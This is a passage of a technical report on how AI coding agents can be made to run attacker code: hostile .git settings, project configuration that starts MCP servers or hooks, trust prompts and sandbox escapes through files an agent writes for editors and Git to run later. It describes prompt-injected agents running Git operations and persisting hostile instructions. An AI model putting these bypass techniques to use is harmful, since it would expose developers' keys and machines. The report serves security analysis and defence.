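The filesystem monitor is the most useful of these to an attacker. In the March 2022 security advisory *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, Steven found that `git status`, `git add` and `git commit` all started it. A hook, by contrast, runs only on its particular event, and on some systems only if its file is marked as executable.

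### Why Git treats them as features

Git's developers debated this on the Git mailing list in 2022. The opening post described running outside programs as "a key extensibility feature" and set out two views of Git's responsibility. One is that Git must withstand hostile data from another machine but may trust what is already on the disk. The other is that people expect local Git commands to be about as safe as a text editor.

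Git's manual is closer to the first view. King's *docs*, an addition to that manual, explains that cloning a stranger's repository and looking through its history is generally safe. Running Git in a `.git` folder from an untrusted source is not safe, because Git executes the commands in that folder's settings and hooks as usual.

Git can't easily tell the two situations apart. King pointed out in 2017 that once someone unpacks a zip file, nothing on the disk records whether the repository inside is trustworthy. Git could ignore all dangerous settings by default, but a contributor to the same exchange, whom Steven quotes, warned that this would affect a lot of people. The contributor also thought that anyone labeling the unsafe settings one by one would probably miss some.

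Steven put the responsibility on the makers of software that runs Git automatically in an untrusted folder. Some of the vendors he contacted replied that Git should fix the problem for everyone. A fix in Git would spare each vendor from having to solve the problem separately, which several have failed to do. But Git can't distinguish a hook that a team relies on from a malicious one, whereas the maker of an agent at least knows when its program is running Git without a request from the user.

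### Folders that arrive with `.git` inside

Cloning a repository downloads the project's files and history but not the original's settings or hooks, and Git creates a new `.git/config` on the developer's machine. A repository shared as a zip file or through a shared drive, synchronised folder or USB stick includes the original `.git` folder, with any setting that names a program.

By default, Git refuses to work in a repository that belongs to another account. This is useful on a shared computer, but a developer who unpacks an archive owns the extracted files, so the check passes.

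This risk predates coding agents, because many editors and shell prompts also run `git status` automatically to display the current branch. According to Steven, Visual Studio Code stopped running Git in untrusted folders in version 1.63.1, released in December 2021, and JetBrains made a similar change to its editors that month. A developer with an unprotected shell prompt could still run a hostile program just by entering an untrusted folder in a terminal, before starting any agent.

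Cloning is safe only if Git works correctly. If a remote repository can make dangerous changes to the local `.git` folder during a clone, Git's developers treat that as a vulnerability and fix it. *Git security vulnerabilities announced* (Newren, 2026) reported fixes for six flaws on 10 November. Some of them affected recursive clones, which also fetch any other repositories that the project includes. A developer who relies on cloning for safety therefore needs an up-to-date Git.

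### Repositories hidden among ordinary files

Git won't store a folder named `.git` inside a project, so a clone can't normally deliver one. But a project can contain the parts of a bare repository under another name, and a clone copies them like any other files.

If a Git command later runs inside that subfolder, Git finds the inner repository before the outer one. The change to Git's *setup.c* that introduced a defence describes the danger: the user thinks Git is using the outer repository's settings, but it is using the inner one's, which the attacker wrote. Cloning correctly leaves behind the outer repository's original settings, but that doesn't prevent this attack.

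A person might never run Git in that subfolder, but an agent is easier to direct there because it reads the project's instructions and often follows them. A post on DEV Community describes how a rules file in a repository can include an instruction for Cursor to run the Git operation that triggers a hook.

The defence is the `safe.bareRepository` setting, available since Git 2.38 in October 2022. Setting it to `explicit` makes Git refuse any bare repository it finds by searching. According to the patch series on the Git mailing list, Git still accepts a bare repository the user names, since that user is evidently not confused about which one they are using. Git reads this setting only from protected configuration, so a hostile repository can't turn it off.

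Few people are likely to have turned it on, because Git still accepts every bare repository by default. An April 2026 patch on the Git mailing list makes refusal the default from Git 3.0, and the tests in Git's source code check for this only in builds with that version's planned breaking changes.

### GitSpawn

On 1 September 2026, the security company Manifold Security published eight findings in seven coding agents under the name GitSpawn. All eight involved folders that arrive with `.git` inside. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) explains that the agents ran Git in the background to check the current branch and which files had changed. The agents left the repository's settings in force, so Git ran whatever program those settings named.

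The agent program ran these checks itself, outside the command sandbox and without an approval prompt. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) quotes Manifold's Francisco Rosales: "The permission model never sees it." The language model had no part in the attack, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented it.

Some agents ran the checks before the user had made any decision about the folder:

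| Agent | When the repository's program could run | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, startup check | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Fixed by version 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex | When the user opened or used the repository | Fixed in command-line version 0.131.0 and in the desktop app |
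| Cursor | During a background check | Fixed |
| goose | When the user started a code review, before any contact with the model | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Grok Build | At the first keystroke | Open in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Open in 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | Before the user logged in | Open in 0.22.3 |

This was the position for Grok Build, Hermes Agent and Qwen Code when Manifold last tested them. paddo later tested Claude Code 2.1.259 with a harmless monitor program. Claude Code did not run the program, although a plain `git status` in the same folder did. That test used Claude Code's non-interactive mode and did not cover the cloud review. Manifold has not named the setting that affects the review, so outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic has fixed that problem.

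### OpenAI's account of the Codex flaws

OpenAI published its own records of the Codex flaws on the same day as Manifold's report. In the record for the monitor setting, which OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI writes, "The helper runs outside Codex's command sandbox and without a user-approval prompt." The helper could read, change or delete the user's files and use anything else the account could reach. OpenAI adds that an ordinary clone doesn't preserve the settings the attack needs. It advised people who had not yet updated to avoid archives and copied folders that might contain an attacker's `.git/config`.

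The flaw affected both the command-line and desktop versions of Codex. Two related flaws affected only the desktop app. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) describes one in which the repository's settings made Git look for hooks in a folder that the attacker controlled. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) describes another in which the settings made Git run a filter when the app inspected the project. OpenAI fixed all three in version 26.519.22136 of the app for macOS and 26.519.21041 for Windows.

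The filter flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, while the other two each score 7.3. The higher score is based on the assumption that the attack requires no action by the user, but OpenAI says the user has to open the prepared folder. A score of 7.3 is probably more accurate for all three.

News coverage of the fixes was not always accurate. Blake's *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* (2026) listed Codex among the agents that attackers could still exploit, but OpenAI's records list the fixed versions. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) reported no evidence of real attacks using the hooks flaw as of 30 November.

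Several groups found these flaws independently, so an attacker who looked for them would probably have found them too. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) credits a researcher from Summoning Team with the hooks flaw, and a second Zero Day Initiative advisory credits a researcher from Ikotas Labs with the filter flaw. OpenAI received both reports on 2 June. According to paddo, vendors also closed five of Manifold's reports as duplicates.

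### Why the problem returned in Claude Code

Anthropic had fixed Claude Code's startup checks twice before Manifold's first report. In version 2.0.34, released in November 2025, Claude Code stopped running `git status` before the user accepted the trust prompt. Nizry found in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the user accepted the prompt.

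Nizry, who works for the code-analysis company Sonar, first tried settings for pagers and diff drivers, but neither worked with the way Claude Code called Git. He then found a setting that makes Git verify signatures when it lists a project's history. Another setting names the program that verifies them, so the repository could supply its own. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.0.71, in December 2025. By version 2.1.193, in June 2026, Claude Code was again running a repository's monitor program at startup.

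paddo attributes the repeated failures to Anthropic's method of repair. Visual Studio Code runs no Git commands until the user trusts the folder. Claude Code, by paddo's account, removes dangerous settings from individual Git calls, so a developer who adds a feature has to remember to protect its calls as well. Anthropic added the cloud review in version 2.1.111, and that feature did not remove the setting Manifold used.

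Waiting for the trust prompt is the simpler rule, but it protects users only until they accept, after which hostile settings take effect unless something else blocks them. The agent must also correctly determine whether the user has trusted the folder. Vulners' *CVE-2026-40068 Claude Code arbitrary code execution via git worktree commondir* records that Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 relied on a Git file that can point to another folder, without checking the file's contents. A repository could avoid the prompt by pointing to a folder the user had already trusted. Products should therefore wait for trust and also remove dangerous settings afterwards.

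### What each defence stops

The `safe.bareRepository` setting, which many discussions of this problem recommend, does nothing about a folder with its own `.git` inside. The company grith demonstrated this on 9 September 2026 with Git 2.43.0 and described the test in *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*. Its tester prepared a folder whose settings named a harmless monitor program, ran `git status` under three configurations, and checked each time whether the program had run. The tester also hid a bare repository in a project to confirm that the setting works against the problem it was designed for.

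| Defence | Folder that arrives with `.git` inside | Bare repository among ordinary files |
|---|---|---|
| Git's defaults | Program ran | Program runs, as Steven showed in 2022 |
| Refusing bare repositories found by searching | Program ran | Git refused to continue |
| Overriding the monitor setting on each call | Program did not run | grith did not test this |

The override should also stop the monitor in a hidden bare repository, because command-line settings take precedence over those of whichever repository Git finds, but it wouldn't stop a hook there. Because grith sells a security product for coding agents, it has an interest in showing that other defences fall short, but the test is simple and its results match Git's documentation of these settings.

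grith also searched the Claude Code program files for these defences. Versions 2.1.263 to 2.1.266 contained both of them, plus an override that disables hooks. grith inferred that Anthropic had added them after version 2.1.252, where Manifold found the cloud review still vulnerable. This doesn't follow, because the startup check could already have used the overrides while the review did not.

Codex 0.153.4 contained neither defence, although OpenAI had fixed the monitor flaw in a much earlier version. A search for two settings can't show how OpenAI fixed it, or how well the fix would protect against other settings.

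### What overrides miss

An override has to name the setting it replaces. This is easy for the monitor, because its setting is called `core.fsmonitor` in every repository. But the repository's author chooses each filter's name, and each name has its own settings. One project might call its filter `lfs` and another `tidy`, so a fixed list of overrides can't cover every possible filter.

The repository also sets which files a filter applies to, through rules called attributes. Git may have to run the filter even for a status check, because when a file might have changed, Git converts its current contents with the filter and compares the result with the stored version. In the Codex filter flaw, the repository supplied both the filter and a setting that pointed Git to the attributes.

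An agent program could first read the repository's settings, list every filter and override each one. This would work whatever the filters were called, but the program would have to repeat it whenever the settings might have changed, and another process could add a filter between the listing and the Git command. The repository also chooses the names of diff drivers, but Git has command-line options that turn off all external diff drivers and text converters.

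Nizry's signature example suggests that even the settings with fixed names are hard to list in full. It combines two settings, neither of which would look especially dangerous to someone checking what a status command might run. Git's developers can also add new settings in any release. Overrides are still worthwhile because they are easy to apply and stop the known attacks, but they can't guarantee that Git will run nothing from the repository.

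### Read-only commands that write files

Even in a repository with harmless settings, an agent can misuse Git through the options it passes. Anthropic lists `git status` as one of Claude Code's read-only commands. That is reasonable for the plain command, although it may update Git's index, the file where Git keeps its latest record of the project's state. Other Git commands that people consider read-only can write much more.

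Git commands that display history or compare versions normally print their results on the screen, but an option can send the results to a file instead. Commey cites an attack on an agent that allowed one of these everyday commands to run without approval. The command overwrote `.git/config` with text the attacker chose, and the next routine comparison ran a program named in that text.

Blocking only the option's full name is not enough, because Git also accepts unambiguous abbreviations of long options. Commey's broker therefore refuses any argument that could be an abbreviation of one of 14 forbidden options. It also requires the Git command to start with an approved action such as `status` or `diff`, since options placed before the action can change the settings or send Git to a different folder.

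The agent program can also parse the command incorrectly, as Codex did with the PowerShell marker described earlier. According to OpenAI's record of that flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), the unapproved Git command could change Codex's configuration, which might then start an attacker's MCP server the next time Codex loaded it. The flaw bypassed only the approval prompt and left the file-system sandbox on. OpenAI notes that the sandbox's default rules on macOS and Linux can block writes outside the permitted locations. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.131.0.

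### Running Git inside a sandbox

A sandbox can limit the damage whichever setting or option caused it. The most obvious improvement is for agent programs to run their own background Git calls in the command sandbox they already have. A hostile monitor program could still start, but only under the same limits as the agent's other commands. Those limits usually still allow it to read the developer's keys.

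Commey's broker applies stricter limits. It specifies which repository and configuration Git uses, so Git can't use a hidden bare repository instead. It also runs Git without network access and prevents it from starting any program other than Git's own tools. A filter then fails regardless of its name, because the kernel blocks the program it tries to run.

The drawback is that legitimate programs fail too. A team's formatting hook won't run, and a project that uses Git LFS may show errors or list unchanged files as modified. The user could approve particular programs, but the approval would have to cover the program file itself, because the repository's author could name a malicious filter `lfs`.

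grith's product takes a different approach and monitors every process that the agent starts, including those that Git starts in turn. In a demonstration with a decoy SSH key, the repository's program attempted four operations. grith blocked two and paused the other two, one of which was reading the key, until the user decided. The prompt named the actual operation, a `git status` trying to read a private key, which is far more informative than a request to approve `git status`. This was the company's own demonstration of a single attack, and the protection for the key still depended on the user's answer.

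A developer who receives a folder with `.git` inside can avoid most of these problems by cloning it and opening the clone in an agent instead. King recommends using Git's `--no-local` option, which makes Git treat the folder much like a remote repository. The clone gets new settings and none of the original's hooks. King warns that the part of Git that serves the clone still has to read the untrusted folder and has a large attack surface, so the safest course is to run that part under an account with few privileges. The clone contains only committed work, so anyone who needs the uncommitted changes would have to copy those files separately. A bare repository hidden among the committed files would also be cloned.

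## Does trusting a folder authorise what its configuration runs?

An ordinary clone doesn't copy the original repository's Git settings, but it does copy the files that configure agents and editors. Teams commit these files so that everyone on a project gets the same tools. Some of these files name programs for the agent to start.

Vendors and security researchers mostly agree that none of this configuration should take effect before the user accepts the trust prompt. They disagree about what the user has agreed to by accepting it.

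### What project configuration can do

Claude Code reads a project's settings from `.claude/settings.json` and its list of MCP servers from `.mcp.json`. Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, have similar files. Between them, such files can:

- define hooks that run when a session starts or the user submits a prompt;
- start local MCP servers;
- name a credential helper, a script that the agent runs to get a login key;
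- allow particular tool calls in advance, so that the user sees no approval prompt;
- set environment variables, which change how other programs behave.

Environment variables are hard to restrict, even though they look harmless. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes a test in which a project's settings used an environment variable to change where Claude Code looked for programs. Claude Code runs Git at startup, so it ran a program called `git` that the repository supplied, after the user had trusted the folder but before they had typed anything. Datadog points out that a list of forbidden variables will always be incomplete, because any program can assign its own meaning to a variable.

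Attackers already use project configuration to run code on developers' machines. Datadog cites a campaign described by Microsoft in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects. Visual Studio Code then ran a task that each project defined. In another case, three malicious JavaScript packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran each time someone reopened an affected project.

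### The order in which an agent should start

A safe startup goes roughly like this:

1. The agent program identifies the folder and checks whether the user has already trusted it, using a record stored outside the folder.
2. If not, it asks. Until the user answers, it uses only the user's and the organisation's settings, and runs nothing that the folder could supply or influence.
3. After the user accepts, it reads the project's configuration and asks separately about anything that the first answer doesn't cover.
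4. It starts the hooks, servers and other programs that the user has allowed.

Even reading a folder's settings before the user trusts the folder is risky, because they can affect whether the program shows the trust prompt. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (May 2026) lists a flaw in which a repository's settings turned off permission checks in Claude Code, which then skipped the trust prompt as well. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.53.

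In the three reports that Anthropic received between mid-2025 and January 2026, Claude Code parsed something from a folder before the user had decided whether to trust it. In the most direct case, as Anthropic describes it, a developer clones a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository's settings define a hook. Claude Code read those settings during startup, so the hook ran before the trust prompt appeared. In all three cases, the fix was to delay the parsing until after the user had decided.

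Nizry found that a credential helper could run too early in the same way. Claude Code called the helper at startup, and a project's settings took precedence over the user's own, so a repository could substitute its own script. By version 2.0.71, Anthropic had fixed both this problem and the Git problem he found.

Delaying when a folder's settings load doesn't help if the program runs something else from the folder first. Plaskett describes a flaw in Claude Code on Windows that involved no configuration file. Before showing the trust prompt, Claude Code called `reg.exe`, a Windows utility, and if the repository contained a file of that name, it could run that file instead. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.90. Several of the GitSpawn flaws also came from running Git too early.

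A stricter fix is to ignore a setting whenever it comes from a project. According to Adversa AI, a repository could once use a setting to make Claude Code send traffic intended for Anthropic's servers to an attacker. Since version 2.0.65, Claude Code has ignored that setting when it comes from a project. This protects users even after they trust a folder, but teams can no longer share the setting through the repository.

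Some products also define what still works if the user declines to trust a folder. In an untrusted folder, Gemini CLI doesn't connect to MCP servers or load custom commands, and it asks before running any tool, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. The editor Theia IDE disables its AI features and ignores the project's AI settings, so the project can't switch off the user's confirmation prompts. Without a usable restricted mode, people who only want to read a stranger's code have a strong reason to trust the folder.

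Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) showed that a project's tasks could run as soon as a developer opened the folder in Cursor's desktop editor, because the editor didn't ask by default whether the developer trusted the folder.

### Cursor's worktree flaw

Cursor's command-line agent has a trust prompt, but in summer 2026 one of its features ran a repository's commands before the user had answered it. The feature creates a worktree, a second working copy of the repository, so that the agent can make changes without disturbing the developer's files. A new worktree lacks installed packages and build output, so the agent runs a setup step. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that this step took its commands from a file in the repository and passed them straight to a shell.

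Manifold Security reported the flaw on 20 July. Cursor released a build on 23 July that moved the setup commands behind the trust prompt. Six days later it closed the report as informative, a category for findings with no security impact, and published no advisory.

According to Manifold, Cursor's reasons were that an attack required the user to clone or open a hostile repository and that the report had not demonstrated a way around the trust prompt. Manifold replied that cloning repositories is what people use the product for. It also noted that in 2025 Cursor had accepted a report of a very similar flaw, in which a file in the same configuration folder started an attacker's server when the user opened the project. That flaw received a CVE number and a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

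Cursor's second reason is hard to reconcile with its fix, which moved the commands behind the trust prompt. Cursor would only have needed to do that if the commands had been running before the prompt. The label may also be a poor measure of severity. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes another report that the bug-bounty service HackerOne first closed as informative, then reopened and reproduced after the researchers objected. The missing advisory matters more than the label, because people on older builds would learn from an advisory that they need to update.

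Even after the fix, the setup step always ran outside the sandbox, including when the user had explicitly turned the sandbox on. Manifold said in August that current builds still did this. Trusting a folder in Cursor's agent could therefore give the repository's setup commands more access than the user had chosen to give the agent.

### The TrustFall dispute

Adversa AI's TrustFall report describes what can happen after a user trusts a folder. Its test repository defined an MCP server and approved that server in the repository's own settings file. When the user accepted the trust prompt, Claude Code 2.1.129 started the server outside any sandbox, with the user's full access and without any action by the model. Anthropic says that project-defined servers have their own approval prompt, but here the repository's settings had already given that approval.

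Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may decide where its trust boundary lies, but objects that users don't learn what they are accepting. Before version 2.1, the trust prompt warned that `.mcp.json` could run code and let the user trust the folder while keeping MCP servers off. The newer prompt asks whether the user created the project or trusts it, and adds, "Claude Code'll be able to read, edit, and execute files here".

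The prompt includes the word "execute", so Adversa AI is not quite right to say that it no longer mentions code execution. But the sentence is about Claude working on files in the folder. Nothing in it suggests that a program chosen by the repository's author will start immediately and be able to read the user's keys and other projects.

Anthropic declined the report. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic considers accepting the prompt to be consent to the full project configuration, including `.mcp.json` and the settings file. It had treated a related flaw in 2025 as a vulnerability because the server started before the prompt. On this view, the boundary is working as designed if the server starts after the user accepts. Anthropic's fixes for the three pre-trust flaws fit this view, since they didn't restrict project configuration after acceptance.

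The researchers also think Claude Code treats settings inconsistently. If a project asks it to skip permission checks, the user sees a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected. The settings that approve MCP servers trigger no second warning, although a server can do harm even if the model never calls a tool. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different surfaces, and that extra protection on one doesn't mean a boundary is missing on the other.

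Anthropic's position is strongest when the user already intends to run the project without a sandbox, because a hostile MCP server adds little risk beyond that. It is weaker for a reviewer who opens the folder only to read the code or ask the agent whether it looks safe, since that person may never have meant to run any of it.

Trusting the folder is also weak authorisation when the user has turned on the command sandbox. Hooks and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox, so the repository's configuration gets more access than its tests, even though the user chose to confine what runs. The user can't learn this from the generic trust prompt.

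Adversa AI recommends that Claude Code reject these approvals when they come from a file inside the project, show a separate prompt with refusal preselected, and ask about each server once. Teams could still share a list of servers, but each developer would have to approve it. In the meantime, an administrator or a developer working alone can set a machine-wide policy that project files can't override.

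### What the prompts disclose

Adversa AI found that three other command-line agents also started a project's servers once the user trusted the folder. It compared their prompts on 7 May 2026:

| Agent | Mentions MCP servers | Lists each server | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | No | No | Trust |
| Cursor's command-line agent | Yes | No | Trust |
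| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |

Gemini CLI's prompt was the most informative of the four, but the repository's author chooses the servers' names. A hostile server called `linter` would look like an ordinary code style checker. A useful prompt would also have to show the command that starts the server, but that command might only point to a script the user hasn't read.

Codex, which Adversa AI did not compare, requires a separate review for hooks. Datadog Security Labs found in August 2026 that even after the user trusts a folder, Codex skips each project hook until the user has reviewed that hook's exact definition. If the definition changes, the user has to review it again. But the review doesn't cover the contents of scripts the hook calls. It also doesn't apply to MCP servers, which Codex started as soon as the user trusted the project.

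A trust decision can also cover more than one project. According to IBM's *Workspace trust*, the company's coding assistant Bob offers to trust a project's parent folder, which extends trust to every folder inside it. This is convenient for someone who keeps their own projects together, but if they later clone a stranger's repository into the same folder, it will presumably be trusted from the start.

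More prompts also annoy people. In *New /worktree command requires approval for setup steps*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reports as a bug that the editor now asks before running setup commands that used to run automatically. The user's example is a routine package installation, where the prompt probably did seem pointless.

### When nobody can answer

Many teams run agents automatically, for instance on a server that reviews each proposed change to a project, where nobody is there to answer a trust prompt. In its August 2026 documentation, Anthropic said that Claude Code turns off trust verification when a user runs it with the `-p` option, which makes it non-interactive. In the November version, Anthropic says that the trust prompt appears in interactive sessions. Google notes that Gemini CLI can't show its prompt in an automated environment.

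Adversa AI tested this on its own repository with Anthropic's official action for GitHub, which runs Claude Code automatically. The action enables a project's MCP servers by itself, so the repository didn't need a settings file to approve them. Seconds after the job started, the test server sent out the machine's environment variables, including a fake secret the researchers had planted. On a real system, those variables often hold the keys for deploying software.

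If accepting the prompt authorises the configuration, it is unclear who authorised it here. It was most plausibly whoever set up the automated job, but that person chose to run the agent on proposed changes in general, usually before knowing who would propose them or what configuration they would contain.

Developers face the same problem on their own machines. A script that runs `claude -p` in a series of cloned repositories will get no trust prompt for any of them. Anthropic offers a "bare" mode that doesn't automatically load hooks, plugins or MCP servers, but users have to choose it. It would be safer to treat a folder as untrusted by default when nobody can answer the trust prompt, and load its configuration only if the person starting the run explicitly asks for it. This would break some existing automated jobs, which may be why vendors haven't done it.

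Adversa AI advises teams not to perform these automated runs on unreviewed changes and to keep production credentials off the machines used for them. Reviewing a change helps only if the reviewer checks the configuration as well as the code.

### Trust that outlasts the files

A user might inspect a project's configuration, trust the folder, and then receive a different configuration with the next `git pull`. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* examines this case in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In all three, the researchers could change an MCP server's command after the user had trusted the folder, and the agent ran the new command at the next start without asking again. They found nine more ways to exploit the same gap in Claude Code.

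This is a check-to-use gap that can last for months, and anyone who joins the project in that time inherits the user's trust.

Mindgard reported the problem to all three companies in February 2026, and they all closed the reports. According to Mindgard, Anthropic answered that trusting a workspace covers its ongoing contents, and that users should rely on normal practices such as code review. OpenAI said that the user had already trusted the repository and that repeated prompts could cause approval fatigue. Google called the behaviour intended.

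Other products, such as Visual Studio Code, require confirmation again when someone changes an MCP server's configuration. Cursor used to attach its approval to a server's name, so an attacker could keep an approved name and replace the command. After Check Point Research reported this, Cursor treated it as a vulnerability and released a fix within 13 days.

Mindgard proposes that agents save a fingerprint of the relevant files when the user grants trust. If the fingerprint has changed the next time the agent starts, it would show the changes and who made them, and wait for approval before running them. Codex already computed such a fingerprint when Mindgard examined it, but didn't use the fingerprint to revoke old trust.

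If the fingerprint covers only the configuration, an attacker can change a script the configuration names without changing the fingerprint. Datadog found this limitation in Codex's hook reviews. Mindgard would also cover scripts and other files that the configuration refers to. But if a server is built from the project's own source code, developers may change it every day, and they would soon approve each change without reading it. No local fingerprint is enough for a server that runs on someone else's computer. Anthropic warns that a remote tool can change after the user has approved it.

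So the guarantee would only be that the agent won't run a new or altered command from the configuration without asking. This would still stop the attacks Mindgard demonstrated with MCP servers.

### What would settle the dispute

Adversa AI writes that whether users make an informed decision is "not a close question", but it offers no evidence from users. Anthropic's position also depends on what users understand, if trusting a folder is to count as more than formal consent.

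An experiment could test this by giving developers unfamiliar projects whose configuration starts a harmless program, and randomly showing them Claude Code's current prompt, its older one, or one that lists every command. After each decision, researchers would ask what the developer expected to run, when, and what it could reach. If most people who accepted the current prompt expected the repository to start programs with the developer's full access, Adversa AI's objection would be much weaker. If they thought they had only let Claude work on the project's files, Anthropic could hardly treat their answer as consent to run those programs.

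Some of the projects should be hostile, to show whether a clearer prompt changes what people do. It might not, since most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. But those testers saw the prompt mid-session, and people may read more carefully when they open a new folder. If they accept the detailed prompt just as often in hostile projects, better wording would matter less than refusing risky settings from projects by default.

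Mindgard says that project configuration rarely changes, so most users would almost never see a new prompt, but it gives no figures. Counting the changes to these files in the histories of public repositories would provide them. OpenAI's objection about approval fatigue would be weak if the files changed a few times a year and serious if they changed every week.

Neither study could show how much a vendor owes a user who accepts the prompt without reading it. But Anthropic needn't wait for either study to make its prompt match its position. It could state in the prompt that a trusted project may start programs outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

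## Can files written inside the project still harm the host?

A trust prompt lets the user judge configuration that a stranger supplied, but after the user accepts it, the agent can write the same kinds of file itself. A sandbox that confines writes to the project folder allows many of these files, and a program outside the sandbox may run them later. This is called delayed execution. A harmless example goes like this:

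1. At four in the afternoon, an agent working in a command sandbox creates `.vscode/tasks.json`, where Visual Studio Code keeps a project's tasks. The new task prints "Good morning" whenever someone opens the project.
2. The sandbox allows the write because the file is in the project folder and isn't on the list of protected files. Codex's default list, for example, omits it.
3. Half an hour later, the session ends.
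4. The next morning, the developer opens the project. The developer has told the editor to run this project's tasks automatically, so the greeting appears.

The task ran with the developer's full access because the sandbox doesn't cover the editor. The sandbox would not have stopped the task from copying the developer's private keys.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) concludes from flaws in four coding agents that an agent's reach includes every file that it can write and the host later trusts. However, the three work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors this.

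### Which programs run project files

Docker lists the files that users should check after an agent has worked in a shared folder. Most of the table below comes from that list.

| Program | Project files that can start code | When the code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | `.vscode/tasks.json`, run configurations in `.idea`, Python interpreters | When the developer opens the project, or when the editor looks for an interpreter |
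| Coding agent | `.claude/settings.json`, `.codex/config.toml` | When a session starts, or on a later event |
| Git | `.git/hooks`, `.git/config` | On a commit, a push or even a status check |
| Build tool | `Makefile`, `package.json`, `Cargo.toml` | When the developer builds or installs the project |
| Continuous-integration service | `.github/workflows`, `.gitlab-ci.yml` | After a push, usually on another machine |

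Editors can run project files without the developer asking. Python projects often have a virtual environment, a folder with its own Python interpreter and packages, and an editor's Python extension may run that interpreter to get information about it. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026) describes how an agent in Cursor's sandbox on macOS could replace the interpreter with another program, which the extension then ran outside the sandbox. The record appeared on 11 August 2026, and Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.1.2.

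One agent can run another's configuration. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124* (June 2026), Cursor's desktop editor ran hooks from a Claude Code settings file without asking for specific approval. The agent could create that file itself, and the hooks ran when its turn ended, possibly only seconds later. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0. In the agents Plaskett reviewed, new hooks normally took effect only when the agent next started, which would make them more useful for keeping access than for gaining it quickly.

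Cursor had a similar problem with Git. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) reports that versions before 2.5 did not properly protect the `.git` folder, so an agent could add a hook that Git would run outside the sandbox the next time the hook was triggered. Cursor had fixed this by February 2026.

A continuous-integration service, which builds and tests a project after each push, may run entirely off the developer's machine, but it often holds the keys for deploying the software. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's classifier now blocks a commit or push if the change would make an automated job send a secret to a new destination. Asking only for the push doesn't clear the change, because the user has to say what it will do when it runs.

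### Protecting files by name

The sandboxes compared earlier make certain files in the project folder read-only. They protect different files, partly because some are useful for the agent to edit. Plaskett's copy of Cursor's configuration shows that in May 2026 Cursor protected most JSON settings under `.cursor` but left the folders for rules, commands, skills and agents writable. These folders mostly hold instructions for the agent. A user might want the agent to record the project's conventions there, but an agent that has followed a hostile instruction could also save that instruction for later sessions. Anthropic's separate sandbox package denies writes to Claude Code's commands and agents folders at the top of the project.

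Protection must also cover files that don't exist yet. Vulners' *Improper Sandbox Protection* describes a flaw in which Claude Code's sandbox left `.claude/settings.json` unprotected if the file was missing at startup. A sandboxed command could create the file and add hooks that run in later sessions. Plaskett lists this among the flaws vendors had fixed by May 2026.

Anthropic's package still has a related gap on Linux, where it builds its list of protected files only once, at launch. The list reliably covers files at the top level of the project, but the package searches only to a shallow depth in subfolders for others like them. If the agent later clones a second repository into the project, the package protects that repository's hooks on macOS but not on Linux.

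Even a complete list can fail if the checker and the operating system read a path differently. Plaskett lists two flaws in which backslashes or other quirks of Windows paths defeated Cursor's protection of sensitive files.

Users can extend some lists of protected paths. An example profile in OpenAI's documentation makes `.devcontainer` read-only in Codex. Editors use the files in that folder to build a container for the project, so those files can also start programs. But users can also write a profile that removes Codex's protection from its own `.codex` folder.

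### Recognising a folder by its contents

Git accepts a bare repository in a folder with any name, as long as it has the right contents. `.git` itself can be a file that points to a folder elsewhere. Techzine reports that alternative Git metadata let an agent bypass Cursor's path-based protection, a flaw that Cohen and colleagues list as fixed in version 3.0.0. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex follows this pointer and makes the target folder read-only too.

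A more general rule would look for the parts Git uses to recognise a repository. This is hard to enforce in the kernel because the sandboxes' file rules match paths, and a command can create the parts one at a time. Each write looks ordinary until the last one completes the repository. The agent program could search the project for new repositories after every command, but an editor that constantly scans for them might find one first.

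The same approach could identify Python virtual environments, which can also have any name but contain a file called `pyvenv.cfg`. Making those folders read-only would have prevented the interpreter flaw in Cursor. It would also stop the agent from installing Python packages there, which is a routine part of its work.

### Confining the programs that run the files

A product can instead confine any process that runs files the agent wrote. If Cursor's Python extension had started the replaced interpreter in the agent's sandbox, the interpreter would have had no more access than the command that wrote it.

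Vendors can do this most easily for programs that their own products start. Claude Code, for example, starts language servers, which analyse source code, and helper commands. Anthropic says both run outside the built-in command sandbox, but its separate package can wrap an individual helper or all of Claude Code.

A command-line agent can't control how the developer's editor, terminal or Git client runs, so the developer would have to build and test the project inside the same sandbox or virtual machine as the agent. This is probably the most thorough remedy for delayed execution, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the dangerous file. However, the developer has to do this every time, since running `make` once in an ordinary terminal runs the agent's changes with the developer's full access.

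### Recording who wrote each file

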